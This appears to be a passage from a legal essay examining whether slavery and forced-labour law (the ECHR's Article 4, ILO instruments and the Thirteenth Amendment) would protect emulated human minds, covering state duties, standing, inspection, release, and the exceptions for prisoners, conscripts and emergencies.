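The duty to protect must not impose an "impossible or disproportionate burden" on the authorities, so no state would have to search every server in case it held a person. In *V.F. v. France* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights rejected a Nigerian woman's complaint partly because she had never contacted the authorities about her situation. That reasoning would leave a copy with no outside connection unprotected, because it could not contact them. But in *Chowdury*, official reports and news stories about the strawberry pickers' conditions were enough to oblige Greece to act before the shooting. Similarly, once journalists had exposed a trade in emulated labour, a government would have to act even if no copy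 had complained.

*S.M. v. Croatia* (2020) sets the limits of the duty to investigate. Stoyanova (2020), in *The Grand Chamber Judgment in S.M. v Croatia*, calls it the first Article 4 judgment on private abuse from the Grand Chamber, the court's highest panel. A Croatian woman said that a man had forced her into prostitution over several months. The judges held that a case counts as trafficking only if the act, the means and the purpose are all present. They also held that an investigation violates Article 4 only if its flaws are serious enough to undermine its ability to establish what happened or who was responsible, and that isolated mistakes do not meet this standard.

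Even so, La Strada International's *ECHR publishes judgement on Article 4* reports that the judges unanimously found a violation. The prosecutors had treated the case as her word against his and neglected obvious leads, such as the Facebook accounts through which he had first approached her. The ruling helps emulated workers, who may be poor witnesses but leave good records. A copy that the firm resets every evening cannot testify about last week, but the data centre's logs might show when the firm ran it, paused it and wiped its memory. A prosecutor who dropped the case without asking for those logs would probably be making a mistake serious enough for the court to find a violation.

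The court also requires officials to act urgently when they could still remove a victim from harm. Rantseva spent about an hour in the police station. For a copy running at 1,000 times human speed, the same delay would last six weeks, and a six-month investigation would last 500 years. The police might first have to order the host to slow or pause the copy.

### The Covenant and the forced labour protocol

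The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights imposes similar duties on a larger group of states. They must "ensure" the rights in the Covenant as well as respect them. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, said in 2004 that a government can violate the Covenant by failing to take reasonable care to prevent, punish, investigate or redress private abuse. States owe this duty to "all individuals" in their territory and subject to their jurisdiction, so a copy would have to show that it is an individual.

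The International Labour Organization's *Protocol of 2014 to the Forced Labour Convention, 1930* is more specific about what governments should do. It requires them to strengthen labour inspection, identify and release victims, and give victims access to remedies "irrespective of their presence or legal status in the national territory", which would suit a worker whose server is abroad. Prosecutors must also be free not to charge victims with crimes their exploiters forced them to commit. This would help copy 412 if the firm made it falsify accounts. The protocol has bound Britain since 2017, but the United States has not joined it or the 1930 convention.

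According to the preamble, the ban on forced labour applies to "all human beings without distinction". The delegates presumably wanted to leave nobody out, but the firm's lawyers would argue that the words "human beings" exclude the copies.

Under a non-binding recommendation that the International Labour Organization adopted with the protocol, authorities who have reason to believe that a victim of uncertain age is under 18 should presume so until they have checked. A government could likewise protect a possible emulated person while experts examined whether it had a mind. A mistaken or malicious report could then freeze a firm's ordinary software for months, so officials would need some evidence before the presumption applied.

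### Whether "no one" includes an emulation

Article 4 provides that "no one" shall be held in slavery, and the Convention does not define "no one". The court has let companies rely on rights that the Convention gives to "everyone", such as freedom of expression. But in *Rantsev* it described the Convention as an instrument "for the protection of individual human beings". It also called the Convention a living instrument, and used that principle to bring a new practice, trafficking, under Article 4. It did not have to consider whether the principle could also extend Article 4 to a new kind of victim.

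The European Court of Human Rights might prefer not to answer. In *Vo v. France* (2004), a hospital had confused two patients named Vo. A doctor tried to remove a contraceptive coil from the wrong patient, Thi-Nho Vo, who was about five months pregnant. He pierced her amniotic sac, and she lost the pregnancy. France's highest criminal court held that a foetus could not be the victim of unintentional homicide. Vo argued that France had therefore failed to protect "everyone's right to life" under Article 2.

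The Grand Chamber ruled against Vo by fourteen votes to three. It found no European consensus on when life begins, and left the question within each state's *margin of appreciation*, the freedom the court gives governments to decide for themselves. It thought it "neither desirable, nor even possible as matters stand" to decide in the abstract whether an unborn child is a person. Even assuming that Article 2 applied, it held that France had done enough because she could have sued the hospital for damages.

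A government that wanted to leave emulations unprotected would rely heavily on this case. European states would probably disagree about emulations even more than about foetuses. The judges in *Vo* observed that states at least agreed that a foetus belongs to the human race, and states might not agree that software does.

Goldman (2020), in *Vo v France and Fetal Rights*, criticises the court for evading the issue, arguing that judges must interpret the Convention even when a question is difficult. The criticism would be stronger if the court evaded the issue in copy 412's case, because several of its reasons for holding back in *Vo* would be missing.

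One reason was that the foetus's life was bound up with its mother's, so the law could protect it through her. But the person with the most power over copy 412 is its owner, whose interests are opposed to its own. The court was also wary of unsettling abortion laws, which balance a foetus's interests against those of the woman carrying it. Freeing a copy would cost the firm money but would not affect anyone's control over their own body. Unlike a foetus, copy 412 could also tell the court that it remembers being free, understands what the firm is doing and wants to leave.

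Speech does not prove that a program has a mind, and a state could fairly ask for time to study the evidence. But letting states decide how to test a claimant does not require letting them decide that no claimant can ever pass. If each state could choose whom Article 4 protects, a government could escape an absolute ban by classifying the victims as things.

The court has also refused to accept a person's weak legal status in national law as an excuse for failing to protect them. In *I.C. v. the Republic of Moldova* (2025), the authorities had placed a woman with intellectual disabilities with a family that made her work without pay. The court found that Moldova's rules on moving people without legal capacity out of institutions had failed her. She was human, so the case does not settle whether "no one" in the ban on slavery and forced labour includes emulated persons.

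In a first case about emulations, the court would probably try to avoid deciding whether Article 4 covers them, as it avoided a similar question in *Vo*. It could assume that Article 4 applied and find no violation because the police had no reason to suspect anything. But if the state had known about the emulations and offered them no remedy, the court would have to decide whether Article 4 covers them.

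### Owners and officials in American law

The Thirteenth Amendment binds private firms directly, so an emulated person it protects would not need to show that a government was responsible. But American courts seldom require officials to protect one private person from another.

In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), social workers had received repeated reports that a father was beating his son, but left the boy with him. When the boy was four, his father beat him so badly that he suffered permanent brain damage. The Supreme Court held that the Constitution's guarantee of due process did not oblige the county to protect the boy from his father. In *Linda R.S. v. Richard D.* (1973), the Court had said that a private citizen has no legally recognised interest in whether the state prosecutes someone else.

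A copy could argue that the Thirteenth Amendment is different because it declares that slavery shall not "exist" and so requires a result. But courts have not generally read that wording as imposing a duty on police officers or prosecutors. The table is based on the assumption that both laws protect emulated persons.

| What happens | European Convention | US Constitution |
|---|---|---|
| The firm enslaves a copy | The state must punish the firm | The firm violates the amendment itself |
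| Police ignore a credible report | The state probably violates Article 4 | The copy usually has no claim against the police |
| Police return an escaped copy to the firm | The state violates Article 4 | The copy has a strong claim, because officials have helped to enslave it |
| Prosecutors bring no charges | The state violates Article 4 if the investigation had serious flaws | Nobody can normally force them to |

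### What Congress could do first

Section 2 of the Thirteenth Amendment gives Congress power to enforce the ban "by appropriate legislation". The U.S. Supreme Court read this power broadly in *Jones v. Alfred H. Mayer Co.* (1968), where Jones alleged that a developer near St Louis had refused to sell him a home only because he was Black. The Civil Rights Act of 1866 gave all citizens the same right to buy property as white citizens, and the Court held that the Act applied to private sellers. It also held that section 2 authorised the Act, because Congress may rationally determine what the "badges and incidents of slavery" are and legislate against them. The badges and incidents are the burdens that went with slavery, such as being unable to own property.

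Pope (2019) notes that courts and legal writers usually distinguish these burdens from slavery itself, which section 1 abolishes. Congress can therefore forbid things that a court would not call slavery. The 1866 Act also covered the rights to make contracts, sue and give evidence. Senator Lyman Trumbull, who introduced it, thought it pointless to call a man free if he "cannot enforce his rights". An act for emulated persons could start from the same list and add a right to move to another host.

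It is less clear whether Congress could pass such an act before any court had recognised emulations as persons. Supporters would say that *Jones* requires only a rational judgement, and that a trade in minds with human memories looks much like a slave trade. The firm would answer that *Jones* lets Congress decide which burdens to lift from the people the amendment protects, but not who those people are.

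McAward, in *The Scope of Congress's Thirteenth Amendment Enforcement Power*, argues that *Jones* is in serious tension with *City of Boerne v. Flores* (1997), where the Supreme Court held that Congress may enforce Fourteenth Amendment rights but may not redefine them. But federal appeals courts have continued to follow *Jones*. In *United States v. Hatch* (2013), for example, one upheld a hate crime law challenged by a man who had helped brand a swastika on a disabled Navajo man's arm.

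Congress's power to protect emulated persons might therefore depend on whether it acted before the Supreme Court ruled. If the Court had already held that the amendment protects only human beings, Congress could hardly use section 2 to overrule it. Before any ruling, Congress could pass a statute backed by hearings and scientific evidence, to which the judges could defer.

Congress could reduce the risk by basing the statute on its power over commerce as well. It could also argue that the statute protects human beings. For example, a lender might demand a brain scan as security for a loan and put the copies to work if the borrower defaulted. Banning that arrangement would naturally extend the laws against peonage. A valid federal act on any of these grounds would override conflicting state laws such as Utah's and Tennessee's.

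### Who could go to court for a copy

Copy 412 cannot file a lawsuit if the firm controls everything it sends and receives. American courts let a *next friend* sue for someone who cannot appear. In *Whitmore v. Arkansas* (1990), the Supreme Court required a next friend to explain why the person cannot act alone and to be truly dedicated to that person's best interests. It also suggested that the two must have a significant relationship. In 2002 a federal appeals court rejected a suit by a group of clergy, lawyers and professors on behalf of prisoners at Guantánamo Bay, because the group had no relationship with the prisoners.

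The accountant's sister could meet this test, and so could the original accountant if she survived the scan. The original would know better than anyone what her copies would want, though a court should ask whether the firm was paying her royalties. But neither woman could sue if the firm kept the copies secret. The person most likely to discover them is an engineer at the data centre, who might never have spoken to a copy.

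A judge who doubted that copies were persons might reject any next friend. In *Naruto v. Slater* (2018), a federal appeals court held that PETA could not act as next friend to a monkey that had photographed itself, partly because the rules on next friends do not extend to animals. The elephants' lawyers did get a hearing under state habeas law.

The European Court of Human Rights has been more flexible. In a 2014 case against Romania, it let a charity bring a claim for Valentin Câmpeanu, a young man with severe intellectual disabilities who had died in a psychiatric hospital. He had no known relatives, and the state had not appointed him a guardian. The charity's staff had seen him only briefly, but the court accepted the claim because otherwise nobody could have brought one. The International Labour Organization likewise recommends that victims of forced labour be able to go to court through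 representatives. A statute could let a public advocate sue for any copy, so a case would not depend on a relative hearing about it.

### Finding the copies

Inspectors can see people working in a factory, but a server running 1,000 emulated accountants looks like any other server. Inspectors would need to know which programs were running and who held the passwords. The encryption that Sandberg recommends to protect emulations from intruders would also hide enslaved emulations from inspectors.

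American inspectors would face constitutional limits too. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that let police read hotels' guest registers on demand, because it gave owners no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they complied. A similar rule for data centres would probably fail for the same reason. Inspectors could ask a judge for a warrant without telling the firm, but they would need either some reason to suspect a particular data centre or a fair system for choosing which ones to inspect.

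Scanning brains may be easier to police than running copies. Present methods need a human brain, a laboratory and many hours of electron microscopy, which are harder to hide than a rented server. A government could license scanning laboratories, as the International Labour Organization recommends for labour recruiters, and require them to record who received each file. These rules would not help it find copies of a file that somebody had already stolen or brought in from abroad.

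If the firm moved its copies to a server in a country that gave them no protection, its own government could not send inspectors there, but it could still act against managers at home. A court in London could order a manager who held the passwords to hand them over, and jail the manager for refusing. Under a 2018 American statute, cloud companies subject to US jurisdiction must produce data they control in response to a warrant, even if they store it abroad. Such a warrant would give investigators evidence but would not free the copies, and it would not reach a foreign host that did no business in the United States.

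### Deleting the victim

The Cypriot authorities destroyed their original file on Rantseva's death under a policy of discarding such files after five years, though a duplicate survived. In an emulation case, the victims themselves might be computer files. A firm that heard about an investigation could delete every copy in seconds, removing the witnesses and much of the evidence that they had existed.

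Existing American law gives some protection without requiring anyone to decide whether a copy is a person. Destroying a record to obstruct a federal investigation is a federal crime with a maximum sentence of 20 years, and the file that stores a copy is a record. The firm might say that it routinely deletes copies every night and did not intend to obstruct an investigation. Investigators can weaken that excuse by acting early to require a cloud provider to preserve records for 90 days, and they can renew the demand for another 90.

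But an order to preserve the file would not by itself protect the person. The host could comply by storing a snapshot of copy 412 while the firm kept making the running copy work. The host could also pause the copy, which would preserve its memories but leave it unable to speak to a lawyer. A judge would need to order the host to keep copy 412 running, stop the firm from giving it work or altering it, and give it a private line to somebody independent.

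### What release would mean

A court order to release copy 412 could kill it if the host took the order as an instruction to stop running the program. It might be safest to leave the copy where it is and have the host cancel the firm's passwords, issue new ones to the copy and treat the copy as its customer. Similarly, a court can remove a violent husband from the family home and let his wife stay. The copy could move later if another host would take it.

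Somebody would have to pay to run the copy in the meantime. The International Labour Organization recommends giving victims of forced labour "adequate and appropriate accommodation", which for a copy means computing power. It also recommends confiscating the profits of forced labour, which a state could spend on running the copies who earned them. The European Court of Human Rights held in *Krachunova v. Bulgaria* (2023) that states must let trafficking victims claim lost earnings from their traffickers. A copy could use that money to pay its host after the emergency support ended.

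The order would also have to cover the firm's stored files. A court could make the firm surrender them, but it could not easily check that no duplicate remained. Each freed copy might therefore need a continuing right to have officials search the firm's systems, because anyone newly started from a hidden duplicate would believe it was still the morning of the scan and would not know about the order.

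## Penal labour, conscription and emergency exceptions

A government could free the accountant's copies from the firm and then put them to work itself, because several of the bans let states compel people to work as a punishment, as soldiers, as a civic duty or in an emergency. The drafters of these exceptions assumed that each person has one body, which tires and eventually dies. That limits how much work a state can get out of anyone, but the limit would not apply to emulated persons.

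### What each law exempts

Article 2(2) of the International Labour Organisation's forced labour convention, *International Labor Convention (No. 29)* (1930), lists several kinds of compulsory work that do not count as forced labour. The table compares them with the exceptions in the Thirteenth Amendment and Article 4(3) of the European Convention on Human Rights.

| | Thirteenth Amendment | Forced labour convention | European Convention |
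|---|---|---|---|
| Convicts and detainees | Punishment for a crime, after due conviction | Work after a court conviction, under public supervision and not for private parties | Ordinary work during lawful detention or conditional release |
| Military service | Not mentioned, but courts allow it | Compulsory service, for purely military work | Military service, or civilian service for conscientious objectors |
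| Civic duties | Not mentioned, but courts allow some | Normal civic obligations and minor communal services | Normal civic obligations |
| Emergencies | Not mentioned | War, disaster, epidemic or another threat to the population | Emergency or calamity that threatens the community |

The exceptions in the two treaties apply only to forced labour, so neither lets a state keep slaves for any reason. In wartime a European state may suspend its ban on forced labour, but never its ban on slavery and servitude. The American wording is looser, because the exception for punishment follows the words "slavery" and "involuntary servitude" and seems to apply to both. In 1871 a Virginia court called convicts "slaves of the State" (Davidson 2025, *No Exceptions*).

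The laws also differ on who may profit from convicts' work. The forced labour convention is the strictest. A public authority must supervise the work, and convicts may not be hired out to private individuals or companies or placed at their disposal. The ILO's committee of experts accepts private employment only if the prisoner freely agrees to it and works in conditions close to those of a free worker.

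The European Convention has no such rule. In 1968 the European Commission of Human Rights, which then screened complaints, rejected one from German prisoners whose prisons had contracted out their work to private firms. Most European states have also ratified the forced labour convention, so they must follow its stricter rule anyway. The United States has not ratified it, and the Thirteenth Amendment does not restrict who may profit from a convict's labour.

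### Sailors and road workers

American courts have added exceptions that the Thirteenth Amendment does not mention. In *Robertson v. Baldwin* (1897), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against four sailors who had signed on to the *Arago*, a private merchant ship, and left it in Oregon because they disliked the job. A justice of the peace jailed them for 16 days until the ship was ready to sail, and a marshal then put them back on board. They refused to work, and officers arrested them for it when the ship reached San Francisco.

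Justice Henry Brown ruled against them for two reasons. He thought servitude was not involuntary if someone had entered it knowingly and willingly, even if they later wanted to leave. He also thought the amendment did not affect services that the law had treated as exceptional "from time immemorial". His examples were military enlistment, sailors' contracts, and the custody of children and wards. He added that the amendment does not distinguish between public and private service.

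The accountant's firm would want to use both of Brown's reasons. It holds a contract in which the original promised her copies' work, and it could compare a copy that leaves its server to a sailor who deserts. But *Bailey v. Alabama* undermined Brown's first reason 14 years later, when the Court held that a state may not use criminal punishment to hold a worker to a labour contract. The second reason cannot help the firm, because employing emulations is not a long-established practice. Justice John Marshall Harlan, who dissented, would have allowed no private exception. He pointed out that the sailors' contract let the captain keep them for as long as the ship stayed away from American ports.

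In 1915, Congress stopped the jailing of sailors for desertion. But the Supreme Court has never overruled *Robertson*, and cited it in *Kozminski* in 1988.

In *Butler v. Perry* (1916), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a Florida law that required able-bodied men between 21 and 45 to work on the roads for six ten-hour days a year, send a substitute or pay $3. Butler did none of these and received 30 days in jail. The Court reasoned that the Thirteenth Amendment was not meant to end duties that people owe to the state, such as serving in the army or on a jury. It approved only work for "a reasonable time" near the man's home.

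A state could try to impose a similar duty on emulated persons, perhaps to maintain public software. A copy running at 1,000 times human speed would experience sixty hours of work a year as almost seven years of non-stop work. A court could prevent this by measuring the time as the worker experiences it when deciding whether it is reasonable. Either way, *Butler* would not help the firm, because the duty is owed to the state.

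### A convict copied 500 times

Suppose a court sentences a software engineer to ten years in prison for fraud. The prison scans his brain without killing him, starts 500 copies and makes them write code. The Thirteenth Amendment allows this only as punishment for a crime "whereof the party shall have been duly convicted", so the state must show that each copy is "the party".

The court gave the engineer a single ten-year sentence, which the original is already serving. The Constitution's ban on double jeopardy stops courts from punishing someone for an offence beyond what the legislature has authorised. If the original and the 500 copies are all one man, as the state would argue, they have ten years to serve between them, or about a week each. If each copy is instead a new legal person from the moment it starts, no court has convicted it of anything, so it has no sentence to serve.

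A legislature might make copying part of the penalty for fraud. That could answer the double jeopardy objection, though 5,000 years of labour for one fraud might still be unconstitutionally cruel. Such a law would not help the state if the copies are new persons, because a legislature cannot make one person serve another's sentence.

The date of the scan also matters.

| Date of the scan | What the copy remembers | Whether it is "the party" |
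|---|---|---|
| After the sentence | The crime, the trial and the sentence | Only if a copy is the same legal person as the original |
| Between the crime and the trial | The crime | Doubtful, since this copy never had a chance to defend itself |
| Before the crime | Neither the crime nor the trial | No, since nothing in its past is criminal |

A copy made from the oldest scan is like an identical twin who was somewhere else when the crime was committed. Courts punish people for what they have done, so a prosecutor could not rely on the argument that the copy has the engineer's character and would have done the same. Even the forced labour convention's rules for colonial workers, which no longer apply, barred governments from making a whole community work as punishment for one member's crime.

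The hardest case is a copy scanned after the original committed a fraud but before the trial. The copy remembers deciding to commit the fraud and might feel guilty about it. The state could charge it separately, and its lawyers would reply that it did not exist at the time of the fraud. Whatever the court decided, it could not substitute the original's conviction for a trial of the copy.

### Ten years by which clock

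If the engineer himself became an emulation and a court treated him as the same man, the prison would have to decide how fast to run him. At 1,000 times human speed, he would experience ten years in under four days. He might welcome this because he would miss less than a week of his children's lives. His victims might object that the public had been protected from him for only a few days.

A prison might prefer to run an emulated prisoner at 1,000 times human speed for ten calendar years, because it would then get 10,000 years of work from him. Even at 50 times human speed, he would serve five centuries. Criminal statutes state sentences in years without specifying whether those are calendar years or years as the prisoner experiences them, because the two have always been the same. The ordinary meaning is calendar time, which here would allow the harsher reading.

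A court could avoid that result by applying the rule that judges read unclear criminal penalties in the defendant's favour, or the Eighth Amendment's ban on cruel and unusual punishments. The Eighth Amendment offers limited help, because the Supreme Court rarely strikes down an adult's prison term for its length. In 2003 it upheld a sentence of 25 years to life for a repeat offender who had stolen three golf clubs. European law offers better protection, because the European Court of Human Rights held in 2013 that even prisoners serving life must have some prospect of release and a review of whether they still need to be in prison.

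The safest rule would be to end the sentence once ten years have passed either for the engineer or on the calendar. The prison could not then gain labour by speeding him up, though doing so could still free him after four calendar days. To prevent such early releases, a legislature could require prisons to run emulated convicts at human speed.

### States that removed the punishment exception

Many American state constitutions copied the exception for convicts. Since 2018, campaigners against forced prison labour have persuaded voters in eight states to remove it.

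| State | Vote | Effect of the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado, 2018 | 66% in favour | No exceptions |
| Nebraska, 2020 | 68% in favour | No exceptions |
| Utah, 2020 | 81% in favour | Does not apply to "otherwise lawful administration" of criminal justice |
| Alabama, 2022 | 76% in favour, as part of a larger package | No exceptions |
| Oregon, 2022 | 56% in favour | Courts may still order community service, treatment and similar alternatives to prison |
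| Tennessee, 2022 | 80% in favour | Inmates may still work |
| Vermont, 2022 | 89% in favour | Bans slavery and indentured servitude "in any form" |
| Louisiana, 2022 | Rejected | Would have exempted the lawful administration of criminal justice |
| Nevada, 2024 | 61% in favour | No exceptions |
| California, 2024 | Rejected | Would have banned involuntary servitude in any form |

The Nevada result is from 2 News' *Nevada Question #4*. In California, KQED reported 53.8% against the measure in an early count, although the state's voter guide had listed no opposition. Louisiana's vote is harder to interpret. The measure's sponsor turned against it after legislators added the exemption, because the state's constitution already banned slavery outright and the new text might have weakened that ban.

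New wording did not quickly change much in prisons. Davidson notes that Rhode Island has banned slavery without exceptions since the 1840s but still requires prisoners to work. In 2022 a Colorado appeals court rejected a prisoner's claim because he had objected only to low pay and lost privileges. An Alabama trial court dismissed a similar suit in 2024 without interpreting the amendment, ruling that the prisoners lacked standing and the state was immune. According to The Marshall Project (2024), Alabama had argued that prisoners who refused to work might lose privileges but not basic rights.

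The prisoners' first major win came in Colorado on 13 February 2026. The Denver District Court's *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2026) describe how Nadia Reed refused to stay for more work after finishing a shift in a prison kitchen. Two other prisoners refused at the same time, so officers charged her with causing a disruption as well as with failing to work. She spent 14 days locked in a cell for 23 hours a day. The state agreed that it had punished prisoners more than 10,000 times in four years for failing to work, though usually less severely.

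Judge Sarah Wallace held that isolating prisoners for refusing to work is involuntary servitude. She ordered the state to stop confining them to their cells for more than 22 hours a day beyond two days, or three over a weekend, and barred it from using extra charges to get around the rule. Losing privileges or credits towards early release does not amount to involuntary servitude on its own, though a court can count it as part of the pressure on a prisoner. She suspended the order for 28 days so the state could appeal.

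The ruling would protect emulated convicts in Colorado if they counted as persons, but its time limit would need adjusting. A prison could isolate an emulated convict by cutting off all sight and sound. A convict running at 1,000 times human speed would experience two days of this as about five and a half years.

These amendments could also help copies that have committed no crime. Tennessee's legislature has excluded software from the meaning of "person" in the state's code, but the state constitution now declares slavery and involuntary servitude "forever prohibited" without using the word "person". A statute cannot narrow a constitution, so a copy in Tennessee could at least argue that the ban covers it. Vermont's text is less promising, because it bases the ban on the principle that "all persons are born equally free".

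### An army made from one recruit

Congress introduced a draft in 1917 for men aged 21 to 30, and several who refused to register argued that it was involuntary servitude. In the *Selective Draft Law Cases* (1918), the U.S. Supreme Court spent most of its opinion on Congress's power to raise armies. It dismissed the servitude argument in one sentence, saying it could not see how requiring a citizen to perform his "supreme and noble duty" in a declared war could be servitude.

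Suppose the army drafts a 20-year-old who is good at flying drones, scans him and starts 10,000 copies. If the copies are all the same man, the army might say that his draft notice covers them, but a law for drafting individuals does not obviously authorise the army to copy them. If the copies are new persons, each needs its own notice. The United States has no active draft, so Congress would have to pass a new law before drafting anyone, and that law could cover copies.

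The Court's reasoning would limit such a law. It held that a just government has duties to its citizens, and that in return they owe it military service when needed. A state that denied copies legal personhood and let firms own them would have a weak claim to their service, because it would have given them nothing. To draft copies on the Court's reasoning, a government would first have to protect them and probably make them citizens. If it classed them as equipment, it could requisition them like trucks and compensate their owners, but only if the slavery bans did not cover them at all.

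Copying would also make it easy to overcome a soldier's conscience. If a recruit decided after a month that killing was wrong, the army could delete him and restart the file from his first day. European states must respect genuine conscientious objection, but the restarted soldier could not claim it because he would not remember deciding that killing was wrong. The army could also keep the file after the war and restart him for the next one, believing he had just been drafted.

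The forced labour convention would at least limit the work that conscripted copies could be made to do. Its exception for compulsory military service covers only work "of a purely military character", so a government could not draft 10,000 emulated accountants and assign them to an arms manufacturer's payroll department. Governments have done something similar with human conscripts. Eritreans sued the Canadian mining company Nevsun, alleging that their country's indefinite national service had forced them to help build a mine that Nevsun partly owned. In 2020 the Supreme Court of Canada refused to dismiss the case, and the company later settled.

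### An emergency that never ends

In an ordinary disaster, exhaustion limits how long anyone can work. Suppose that during an epidemic a government orders 200 copies of a nurse to staff a telephone advice line. The host resets them every eight hours, so they are always fresh, remember only the current shift, and believe that the epidemic has just begun. After three years, the government has had 600 years of round-the-clock nursing from them.

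The forced labour convention's exception for emergencies covers fires, floods, epidemics, plagues of insects and anything else that threatens the survival or welfare of all or part of the population. It sets no maximum period. The committee of experts limits compulsory work to what the situation strictly requires, but that test depends on how long the danger lasts, regardless of how much any one person has already worked. The convention's old transitional rules protected individual workers with a limit of 60 days a year, but that limit never applied to emergencies.

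European officials have sometimes interpreted "emergency" broadly. In 1963 the European Commission of Human Rights rejected a complaint from a Norwegian dentist whom the government had ordered to work in the far north, where few dentists wanted to go, and some of its members relied on the emergency exception. If a shortage of dentists can count as an emergency, a government might argue that a decades-long shortage of nurses does too.

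A court could reply that a shortage is no longer an emergency once the government has had time to hire or train people, or to ask for volunteers. With emulations that time would be short, because the government could copy one willing nurse in an afternoon. This weakens the case for compelling anyone, and a government that kept compelling the same nurse for three years would have to explain why it could not find a volunteer.

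### Whether a private owner could use the exceptions

The firm could not use most of these exceptions by itself, because it cannot convict or draft anyone or declare an emergency. A government would have to compel the copies to work and then let the firm benefit.

In an emergency, a government could declare the firm's payroll service essential and order the copies to keep it running. In April 2020 President Trump used emergency powers to keep American meat-processing plants open, but their workers could still resign. The convention's exception for emergencies does not require the employer to be a public body, so the firm could benefit for as long as a real danger lasted. The firm would still not own the copies, because the ban on slavery has no exception for emergencies.

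Punishment is the more serious risk in the United States. After the Civil War, Southern states leased convicts to mines, railways and plantations, and Alabama did so until 1928. If copy 412 falsified accounts and a court convicted it, a state could contract to supply the copy's labour to the firm, which might have ordered the fraud. Federal law restricts interstate sales of "goods, wares, or merchandise" made by prisoners, but that phrase would probably not include bookkeeping.

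Davidson cites an estimate that about 80% of American prison work is maintenance, such as cooking and cleaning for the prison itself. A prison for emulated convicts would have no kitchens or laundries, so nearly all its work would be for people outside the prison.

The Supreme Court has prohibited one variation on convict leasing. In Alabama, an employer could pay a convict's fine and have the convict work off the debt. A convict who quit faced a new conviction and a larger debt. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1914), the Court struck this down as peonage because the convict was working under a contract with the employer and no longer serving a sentence. The firm therefore could not pay copy 412's fine and make it work to repay the money.

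Even where convict leasing is lawful, the state has to convict each worker separately. A firm that wanted 1,000 convict accountants would need 1,000 trials, which might cost more than hiring people. But if a court held that "the party" includes every copy of a convicted person, a single conviction could give a private business as many forced workers as its computers could run.
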